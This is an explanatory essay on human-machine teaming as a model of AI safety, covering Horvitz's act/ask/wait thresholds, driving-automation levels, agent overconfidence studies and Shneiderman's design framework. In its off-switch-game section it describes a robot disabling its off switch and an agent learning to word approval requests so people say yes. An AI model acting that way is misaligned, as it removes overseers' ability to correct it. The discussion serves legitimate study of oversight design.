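# Human-machine teaming and mixed-initiative oversight as a model of AI safety

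## What human-machine teaming means and what it asks of the human

Human-machine teaming is the practice of designing work so that a person and an automated system share a task, and each can contribute, correct the other and take over. Engineers and psychologists developed it for cockpits, control rooms and office software. It has since become a model for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In this model, safety depends largely on dividing work and control well between a competent person and a capable machine.

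Hands-free driving is a familiar case. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It is due in Germany at the end of 2026. The car can start a lane change itself to overtake a slower vehicle or reach the lane for an exit. Mercedes-Benz says drivers must always be ready to take over.

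Most of the subject's vocabulary applies to this car. The driver is the supervisor, the person responsible for catching and correcting the machine's errors. A handoff occurs when control passes from the machine to the person, or back. The arrangement has mixed initiative, meaning that either the person or the machine may start an action, ask a question or take control. For example, the car may begin a manoeuvre that nobody requested, and the driver may overrule it at any moment. Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, pursued mixed initiative at Microsoft Research with software that accounts for its uncertainty about what the user wants before acting.

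Machines can begin handoffs too. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, uses a camera to monitor the driver's face and switches itself off if the driver pays too little attention. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the driver has to be watching already because Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong.

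The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) counts an AI system as a teammate if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. The system need not resemble a person. According to the report, a person working with an animal is often a better comparison than two people working together. Teaming also doesn't imply any loss of human control, since who commands whom is a separate choice that depends on the task.

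Interdependence is the demanding part of that definition. A designer could assign each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, and still end up with a bad team. The National Academies describe an experiment in which a synthetic teammate helped two people operate a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted English but did not anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. Over time, the people began to act as the machine did, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

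The committee also says that a successful team should outperform either member working alone, which researchers call complementarity. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that the hope of combining complementary strengths motivates much recent work on people and AI agents, though they describe the research as fragmented. The National Academies caution that it is unclear whether models of human teams, or of people working with animals, fit teams that include AI.

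### Approving and watching

A supervisor may have to approve each action before the machine takes it, or may watch the machine work and intervene when necessary. People often call both arrangements "human in the loop", but they differ greatly because only in the second does the machine carry on if the supervisor does nothing.

Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often pause to ask their users for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the same person both the customer and the overseer. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to the older practices of preventing harm in aviation, authorising the use of autonomous weapons, and supplying labels and corrections for machine learning. These are different jobs, and a person placed "in the loop" may not know which one the designers had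 in mind.

The driver of a hands-free car is a watcher, and so is an operator overseeing a system that works too fast, or on too many cases, for anyone to stop an individual error. The National Academies call the second arrangement "on-the-loop" control. The operator is not expected to step in before a mistake happens, but can turn the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. This limits the damage from a run of errors but does not prevent the error that revealed the problem.

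### Levels of automation

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished between approving a computer's actions and watching them, using a scale with ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At higher levels, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, but at the top it does so only if it decides to, or not at all.

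A single scale of automation is too coarse for many systems. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four kinds of work a machine might do: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. Software that marks suspicious patches on a medical scan may automate much of the analysis and none of the treatment. An autopilot holding a course automates much of the action but leaves the choice of course to the pilot. They also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A driver with a hands-free system steers less but now has to monitor the machine that steers.

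Cars have their own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that Wendling's committee maintains. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation under all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for teaming. SAE International's flow chart for designers separates them by whether the driver must supervise the feature during normal operation and, if not, whether the driver is still the fallback, who takes over when the feature is not operating normally. The last column below gives the short descriptions from *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

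| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without warning | "You drive, you monitor" |
| 3 (conditional) | The system | The person in the driver's seat, on request | "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request" |
| 4 (high) | The system, within a limited area or set of conditions | The system | "When engaged, system drives, you ride" |

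The new Mercedes system and Super Cruise both leave the driver in the level 2 role, however little the driver steers. At level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must take over when prompted. In an interview with SAE International, Wendling argues that a level 3 car cannot sensibly hand over control in a situation that is both dangerous and urgent, so it has to manage all such situations itself and pass control afterwards. It may sometimes be able to pull over unaided, but it remains level 3 because this isn't guaranteed, for example if it fails on a bridge with no shoulder. A level 4 car must always be able to reach safety by itself.

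A person may still have work to do at level 4. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, a person may have to drive at level 3 to keep the trip safe, whereas at level 4 a person may have to drive only to reach the destination. Wendling's example is a driverless car that gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and signals an operations centre. The car remains at level 4 if someone there sends it instructions for getting past and it carries them out, but it is at level 3 if that person drives it remotely with a joystick.

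Two carmakers have pulled back from level 3. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series planned for April 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*; Mercedes had pulled back earlier. BMW's system let drivers do other things only on motorways with physically separated lanes, at up to 60 km/h. Work on cars that need no driver has continued, and a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). For BMW and Mercedes, though, the near future is level 2, where the driver alone is responsible for watching the road.

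*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between what SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation offers and what its various audiences understand and need, though it concedes that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. The levels also have a more basic limit for questions of safety. As the standard makes explicit, a level describes the role that designers expect a person to play, not whether the person plays it. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

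### Notice, judge, act in time

A supervisor is a safeguard only if they can notice that something is wrong, judge what the right response is, and act in time to prevent harm.

Suppose a ladder falls off a truck in front of a hands-free car and the car does not slow down. The driver has to see the ladder, realise that the car is not responding, decide whether to brake or swerve based on what is in the next lane, and act before the car reaches the ladder. A driver who sees the ladder late, swerves into another car, or brakes too late has failed at a different part of the job, but the result is much the same.

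These parts follow Sheridan's old account of supervisory control. As the National Academies summarise it, the operator sets goals, monitors whether operations are normal, diagnoses difficulties and intervenes. The European Union's AI Act makes similar demands, which Mitchell and colleagues say include the abilities to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override. The three-part test also requires the human to act in time, because even a correct intervention can't prevent harm that has already happened.

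Because a supervisor needs all three, weaknesses multiply:

P(error caught) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, having noticed) × P(act in time, having judged correctly)

A supervisor who succeeds nine times in ten at each of the three steps catches about 73% of the machine's errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But supervisors can also introduce errors by overruling a machine that was right. If a machine errs in 100 cases out of 10,000, this supervisor prevents 73 errors. Wrongly overruling the machine in 73 of the 9,900 cases it had right, or about 0.7% of them, would cancel that gain, assuming both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The more reliable the machine, the fewer errors there are to catch, and the fewer mistaken corrections it takes to cancel the benefit of catching them.

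Which part of overseeing a machine is hardest depends on the work. Most drivers know what to do about a ladder on the road once they see it, so the hard part is noticing it and reacting fast enough. Someone reviewing a long computer program written by an AI system may have all afternoon but find it hard to tell whether the program is correct. Requiring approval for every action removes much of the time pressure, because the machine waits, and ensures that the person is shown each request, but they may still not see what is wrong with it.

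Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, can undermine both noticing and judging. A person with this bias may never look for an error, or may see a warning sign and explain it away because the output seems certain.

A machine's confidence is useful to its supervisor only if the machine is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated machine gives with 80% confidence are correct. The supervisor can then use the machine's confidence to find the doubtful cases and focus on them. A supervisor who relies on the confidence of a badly calibrated machine will focus on the wrong cases.

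Even a well-calibrated supervisor with plenty of time may be unable to judge some outputs at all. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided, for instance by having another AI system look for flaws and explain them to the person. Google DeepMind calls this "amplified oversight."

### Three positions

Advocates of human-machine teaming hold that good design can enable a person to notice, judge and act in time. They see the main safety problem as how to divide the work, which includes what the machine should do alone, when it should ask the person, and how control should pass between them. Horvitz's mixed-initiative systems are an early and precise version of this idea.

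Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that people can fill the role. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators out of practice for the moments when they are needed. These researchers doubt that people can do all three parts of the job, especially noticing and acting in time, and their doubt grows as the machine becomes more reliable.

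The other objection comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. As AI systems take on work that exceeds human expertise, even an alert, well-trained supervisor with plenty of time could be unable to tell a good output from a bad one.

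## How Horvitz's mixed-initiative systems decide when to act, ask or wait

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) formalizes the case for teaming by turning the question of who should take the initiative into a calculation. It describes software that helps office workers make appointments from their email. The software estimates how likely the user is to want help, weighs the value of helping against the disruption of intruding, and then acts, asks or does nothing.

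### The dispute over software agents

In the 1990s, interface designers disagreed about how much a computer should do unasked. Ben Shneiderman, at the University of Maryland, argued for "direct manipulation", in which users act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and see the results immediately. Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, which are programs that learn a person's interests and act on their behalf. The two debated in public twice in 1997, and their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts.

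Shneiderman was mainly concerned with responsibility, arguing that people who can see their options and predict what their actions will do are willing to answer for the results, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer. Maes answered that the web had become too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, so people would have to delegate, as they already do with car repairs. Maes would not want to fix an engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. One agent from Maes's lab looked ahead through the links on a web page for topics its user seemed to like. Another negotiated over second-hand CDs within price limits its owner had set.

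Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath the surface if what users saw stayed predictable. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that her lab's agents were for tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting an irrelevant web page, does little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that operators in an emergency are likely to switch off an automatic system whose behaviour they cannot predict, even if it could have helped.

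Horvitz proposed combining direct user control with automation. He argued that agents failed because they guessed badly at what users wanted, ignored the benefits and drawbacks of acting, acted at bad times, and gave users too few chances to guide them or correct their work.

### What LookOut does with an email

Horvitz tested these ideas on LookOut, a system that worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used its header, subject and text to estimate the probability p that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule something. It made this estimate with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

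If p was low, LookOut did nothing. If p was in a middle range, it asked whether the user wanted help, in one mode through an animated character that listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If p was high, it searched the message for a date and time without asking, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. If a message written yesterday proposed meeting "tomorrow", LookOut drafted the appointment for today.

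If a message made it clear that the user would want a meeting but didn't make the time clear, LookOut opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred software that does less but does it correctly, because users then have less to undo.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that LookOut can only act or wait. Four outcomes are possible, because the user either wants help or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The value of each choice is then the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

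Value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should choose whichever is higher. Plotted against p, each value is a straight line, and the lines cross at the probability where acting and waiting are equally good. Horvitz calls this threshold p\*. To find it, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the cost of acting when the user does not, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Setting the two values equal gives p\* × B = (1 − p\*) × C, and therefore:

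p\* = C / (C + B)

The system should act when p is above p\*. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9.

The threshold also changes with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be more certain before opening it. A bigger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user loses more if the system fails to help.

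### Asking as a third option

A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action does. It is also worth less than a correct action, because the user has to answer before getting any help. The following utilities are only an illustration, on a scale where 100 is best:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 0 |
| Ask | 80 | 70 |
| Wait | 20 | 100 |

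With these numbers, acting is worth 100p, asking is worth 70 + 10p and waiting is worth 100 − 80p. A system that could not ask would switch from waiting to acting at p = 0.56, where either choice is worth about 56. Asking at that point is worth about 76.

Asking is better than waiting when 70 + 10p exceeds 100 − 80p, which is true when p is above about 0.33. Acting is better than asking when 100p exceeds 70 + 10p, which is true when p is above about 0.78. The system therefore waits below 0.33, asks between 0.33 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78.

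A costlier mistake changes this. Suppose that the software sends a reply to a client instead of drafting an appointment, so that an unwanted action is much worse than before:

| Value of an unwanted action | Asks above | Acts above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| −100 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| −900 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

As the harm from an unwanted action increases, the threshold for acting alone rises towards certainty. The system still starts asking at 0.33, because that harm does not affect the choice between waiting and asking. The rule is attractive for safety because one system can handle harmless jobs almost independently and consult the user about nearly every dangerous one, without the designer having to choose a single level of automation for both.

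The system asks less often when an unneeded question is worth less. If such a question is worth 40 instead of 70, the system in the first example asks only when p is between 0.50 and 0.67. If it is worth less than 25, the system never asks, and simply waits when p is below 0.56 and acts when p is above it. Approval prompts for AI agents involve the same trade-off, since each prompt takes some of the user's attention.

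LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own. They could also skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly.

Researchers still use this framework. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) adapts it to programming assistants, which may notify the developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. Systems that route cases between a human expert and an AI make a similar comparison. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues extend the geometry to any number of options. Each option has its own line, and the best option at a given p is the one whose line is highest.

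Tang and colleagues also make two corrections that matter for more powerful systems. First, a single calculation misses the value of waiting, because a system that stays silent now can gather more evidence and step in later. Second, they argue that authorisation should be a hard limit. Under Horvitz's rule, a high enough probability can justify any action whose possible harm is finite, so even the system with a mistake valued at −900 acts alone at p = 0.99. Under a hard limit, the system first removes every action it has no permission to take and then compares the rest, which can include asking for permission.

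### Keeping mistakes cheap

A system that follows the rule will still guess wrong. Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles limit the harm when it does.

LookOut timed its offers of help according to the user's attention. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the scheduling tools themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. It could also learn a particular user's pace. A user who is still reading has less attention available to judge an offer.

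Bad guesses were easy to correct. The user could edit the draft appointment before saving it, and even a wrong guess usually left the calendar open near the right date. If the user ignored a question, the animated character waited for a time that increased with p, then made an apologetic gesture and vanished.

Making actions easy to correct also lowers the threshold for acting, because an unwanted action then does less harm. In the example above, an undo button that raised the value of a mistake from −900 to 0 would lower the threshold from 0.98 to 0.78. A designer who wants a system to do more by itself can therefore improve its guesses or make its actions easier to reverse.

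Users could also click an icon that was always on the screen when LookOut failed to detect that they wanted help, and they could decline an offer by closing the message. In manual mode, LookOut took no action until the user clicked the icon, but it could display a red tick whenever it would have acted. The user could then point at the icon to read what LookOut would have done. This let people check the software's judgement before relying on it.

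Finally, LookOut learned from use. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored it as an example of a message that called for scheduling, and it retrained itself on a timetable the user could set. Tang and colleagues point out that when a system that learns this way stays silent, it gets no answer from the user and so has no evidence of whether help was needed. LookOut partly avoided this problem because users who wanted an appointment could make one by hand, which left a record. There is no such record when the user never notices the need, as with a driver who has not seen a hazard.

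### What the rule assumes

Horvitz's rule leads to good decisions if four conditions hold:

- The machine's probabilities are well calibrated.
- The designer or the user knows what each outcome costs.
- The user recognises a wrong action and can stop or undo it.
- The machine has no stake in the user's answer.

LookOut came close to meeting all four, mainly because little could go wrong with a draft appointment, but they are harder for more capable agents to meet.

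Overconfidence makes a system act when it should ask. In the first example, a system that estimates p at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 will act, which is worth 60, when asking would have been worth 76. If a mistake is valued at −900 and the system is overconfident enough to act, the average result at the same true probability is −300.

AI agents have often been this overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then had other agents running on the same model estimate the probability that each solution was correct. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks and found that every model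 overestimated its chances before starting. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, was 13 to 15 percentage points too high.

Training and rescaling can both improve a model's calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether its whole attempt at a simulated household task would succeed. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Kaddour and colleagues nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.2 Codex just by rescaling its estimates afterwards.

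For the rule to be useful, the probabilities must be calibrated and must also differ between good and bad cases. A reviewer that answered "35%" for every solution would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide which ones a person should check. GPT-5.2 Codex gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and rescaling the scores does not change their order.

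Estimating how much harm a wrong choice would do is harder for agents than it was for LookOut, because people disagree about what an agent may do without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 scenarios in which an agent might act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three annotators agreed on only 79.

The ten models in the study moved in the direction Horvitz's rule recommends, but unevenly. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by up to 65 points for some models and not at all for another. All ten also stopped to ask less often when they carried out tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The conditions also differed in that the models had to come up with the action themselves in the tool tasks.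 Still, an agent that gives sensible answers about when to ask may not ask at those times when it carries out a task.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested the rule more directly. Their models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. With these scores, Horvitz's formula gives a threshold of λ / (1 + λ), so a model should answer only above 91% confidence when λ is 10, and above 99% when λ is 100. The models, mostly from 2025, were told the penalty but still answered almost every question.

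The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a set of very difficult questions, this improved the average score of all ten models under high penalties. The rule was correct, but the models' stated confidence was far too high, so all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would have got by never answering.

These results are a reason to build the rule into the software around a model rather than trust the model to apply it. Pochampally found that three of the models made the right decision in at least 97% of cases when given an explicit written policy. They seem much better at following a clear rule about when to ask than at working one out from the costs.

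Asking helps only if the agent asks about the right thing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information agents need and tests whether they request it. Agents that succeeded on 75% to 89% of tasks with full information succeeded on only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only 24% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

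The user's answer can be wrong too. One agent in *PersonaCUABench* asked each of the four simulated users which year they meant. All four said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed each time. Horvitz implicitly assumes that the answer will be useful when he assigns utilities to asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses how much the value of consulting a person depends on that person's judgement. In the model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options.

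Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting a perfect judge decide is worth 6, because the judge allows only the good actions. But if the person deciding is wrong 40% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, letting them decide is worth only 2, the same as acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal in size, as here, consulting a person is better than acting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be by acting. A robot that is right 90% of the time gains from consulting a supervisor only if the supervisor is wrong less than 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

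Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. These are the payoffs if the code runs:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
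|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks but cannot tell the user which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve only if the computer is new, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, which could crash an old computer. Their average payoff is then 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve only code that matches the computer, for an average of 2. A request for approval should therefore include what the machine knows about the action.

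The last condition, that the machine has no stake in the answer, could be assumed for LookOut because its utilities measured outcomes for the user. The robot in the off-switch game also has a reason to leave its off switch working, because it shares the human's goal and is uncertain what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of its objective may do better by disabling the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. An agent whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks could learn to ask less often, or to word its questions so that people say yes.

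## How shared control became a mainstream answer to AI safety

Horvitz's 1999 rule for when software should act, ask or wait was about email and calendars. By 2015 he was applying the same outlook to AI safety in general. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) responded to a year of public warnings that AI might threaten humanity. Tom Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, and Horvitz was a former president who ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond.

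In "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015), Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz asked computer scientists to focus on five risks that were growing as people came to rely on automated systems for important decisions: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, control shared between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth.

### Shared control as a remedy and a risk

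Dietterich and Horvitz give the example of a self-driving car that takes an instruction too literally. Its passenger asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour. They regard many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on this mistake. They propose a form of mixed initiative in which the machine should reason about what people intend, know when to stop and "ask for directions", and always be open to feedback.

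They were also enthusiastic about what people and machines could do together. Players of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, had taken three weeks to work out the structure of a retroviral protein that neither people nor computers had solved alone. In another project, software classified galaxies and requested input from astronomers when the task required their expertise.

But such teams create the fourth risk on the list, because it is hard to pass control quickly between a person and a machine. Dietterich and Horvitz point to airline accidents, such as China Airlines Flight 006, in which pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood the situation. An operator who has not been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of what is happening and may make bad decisions. Dietterich and Horvitz propose that AI should help with this too, by predicting when a person will have to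 take over and supplying the information they will need.

That proposal works only for difficulties the machine can predict. A car can warn its driver about roadworks marked on its map, but not about an obstacle it fails to detect.

Dietterich and Horvitz were sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but did not dismiss the subject. Some writers expected an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a more intelligent version of itself, which designs a better one still. Dietterich and Horvitz thought this conflicted with what computer scientists understood about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires, but accepted that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. The argument from complexity is not strong, because limits on how fast any algorithm can solve a problem leave open how far machines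 could surpass people at solving it.

They also warned that a system need not be especially intelligent to be dangerous. One that controlled large weapons or much of the world's financial markets could do great harm without careful oversight. They therefore thought that even scientists who considered the risk small and distant had reason to support research on every way people could lose control of AI. But they considered the five nearer-term risks more important, and researchers could start on those at once.

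### What Horvitz has said about losing control

Horvitz was more confident in public. In January 2015, the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported Horvitz's response to the worry that people might lose control of some kinds of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Horvitz's reason was that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. This was a prediction about human conduct and did not depend on any limit to what machines could do. In a 2017 editorial, which the Computing Community Consortium (2017) reproduced on its blog, Horvitz wrote that fears of superintelligence and loss of control echoed "age-old stories".

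The technology then improved faster than the 2015 article had suggested, in which Dietterich and Horvitz had written of "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. In autumn 2022, Horvitz tried an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 while chairing Microsoft's internal committee on responsible AI. Horvitz (2023), in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, recalled being "awestruck" and compared the improvement over the previous model to a phase transition in physics. In this mostly hopeful essay, he calls for technical work and policies to guard against misuse and unintended consequences, and does not mention extinction.

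That same week, Horvitz signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997.

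Horvitz could sign the statement without thinking extinction likely, since a small chance of a huge loss can deserve priority. The 2015 article had already called for research on risks that its readers might consider very small, but it put nearer risks first, while the statement gives extinction a much higher priority.

In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Horvitz wrote that neural networks' abilities were emerging faster than scientists' understanding of the principles behind them. In a February 2026 talk, he said that companies producing AI models would at some point "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily (*Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026) interpreted this to mean that the companies cannot guarantee safety in everything their customers do with the models. If so, more of the responsibility for preventing harm falls to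 the organisations and people who use the models.

Microsoft still treats human control as the goal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in September 2026 that advanced AI must remain under human control, as Compton reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (2026). But Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe.

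### Shneiderman's case for having both

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that more automation need not mean less human control. If it always did, shared control would be a compromise that gets worse as machines improve. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale and the six levels for cars each put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other. Shneiderman makes them separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both.

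One of Shneiderman's examples is a pump that gives pain medicine to hospital patients. It could take four forms:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock enforces a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and limits the total over a few hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger. Software uses sensors and data about the patient and the disease to choose a suitable dose, and prevents an overdose. |
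| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

Shneiderman prefers the design that combines high human control with high automation. It would explain to patients why their medicine is limited, and a hospital control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps for failures and unsafe use.

The design is good because it gives each decision to the side that has the information for it. Body sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels, so the patient decides when to ask for relief. The software can account for the patient's illness and previous doses, so it decides how much is safe.

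Shneiderman does not want high human control everywhere. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could intervene, so it needs very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. People may also want little automation in activities such as playing the piano. Too much human control can be dangerous, which is why some cars have a breath test that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies Shneiderman's framework more strictly and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in itself. Its example is a trading algorithm that could destabilise a market before any trader can react.

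The framework is persuasive about design but gives less support to human supervision as a safeguard. The patient with the pump controls when medicine arrives but cannot check whether the software has calculated the dose correctly. In another of Shneiderman's examples, lift passengers choose the floor while triply redundant safety systems stop the lift from falling. In both cases people have plenty of control over what the machine does for them, but their safety depends mostly on engineering and on monitoring by someone else. A driver in a hands-free car, by contrast, has to watch for the car's errors.

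Shneiderman acknowledges some of this difficulty. The open questions in the paper include how people can stay vigilant when they have little to do, and how they can keep the skills they need when automation fails. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, it is hard to test whether a product is high on both.

### From design advice to law

By 2019 Microsoft had turned the tradition into 18 guidelines for products that use AI, proposed in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). Horvitz was a co-author, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* describes the work as a synthesis of more than 20 years of design thinking and a celebration of the twentieth anniversary of his 1999 paper.

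The guidelines cover a person's first use of a product, normal use, what happens when it goes wrong, and how it changes over time. In Shneiderman's summary, they require a system to make clear why it did what it did and to learn from the user's behaviour. LookOut had already done something similar with calendars, letting users read what it would have done and retraining itself on their choices, but the guidelines applied to AI products generally.

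The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming requires more of an assistant than explaining itself and learning from its user. Its standard for the whole team is complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI do better together than either would alone. An assistant that does both could still fail this test, for instance if reading its explanations took longer than doing the work would have taken.

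Shneiderman objects to the word "team" altogether, arguing in the 2020 paper that computers are not teammates and should instead support what people do by reducing their workload and keeping them safe. The dispute is partly about words, since the National Academies' idea of a teammate allows a person to be in command. It also continues Shneiderman's argument with Maes about who takes the blame when software goes wrong.

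European law has also adopted the idea, in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its outputs, intervene, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, and disregard or reverse the system's outputs.

A manufacturer can supply some of these abilities more easily than others. It can build and test a stop button. It can also warn people about automation bias, but a warning does not ensure that a tired person will stay sceptical after reviewing hundreds of outputs.

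### The case for a responsible person

Supporters of shared control can argue from existing evidence, because systems in use fail in ways that people can record and study. Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict flu outbreaks from people's searches, worked at first and then failed, partly because search algorithms and users' behaviour changed. Google withdrew it. Shneiderman also credits flight data recorders with much of the improvement in civil aviation, because investigators can use them to reconstruct what went wrong.

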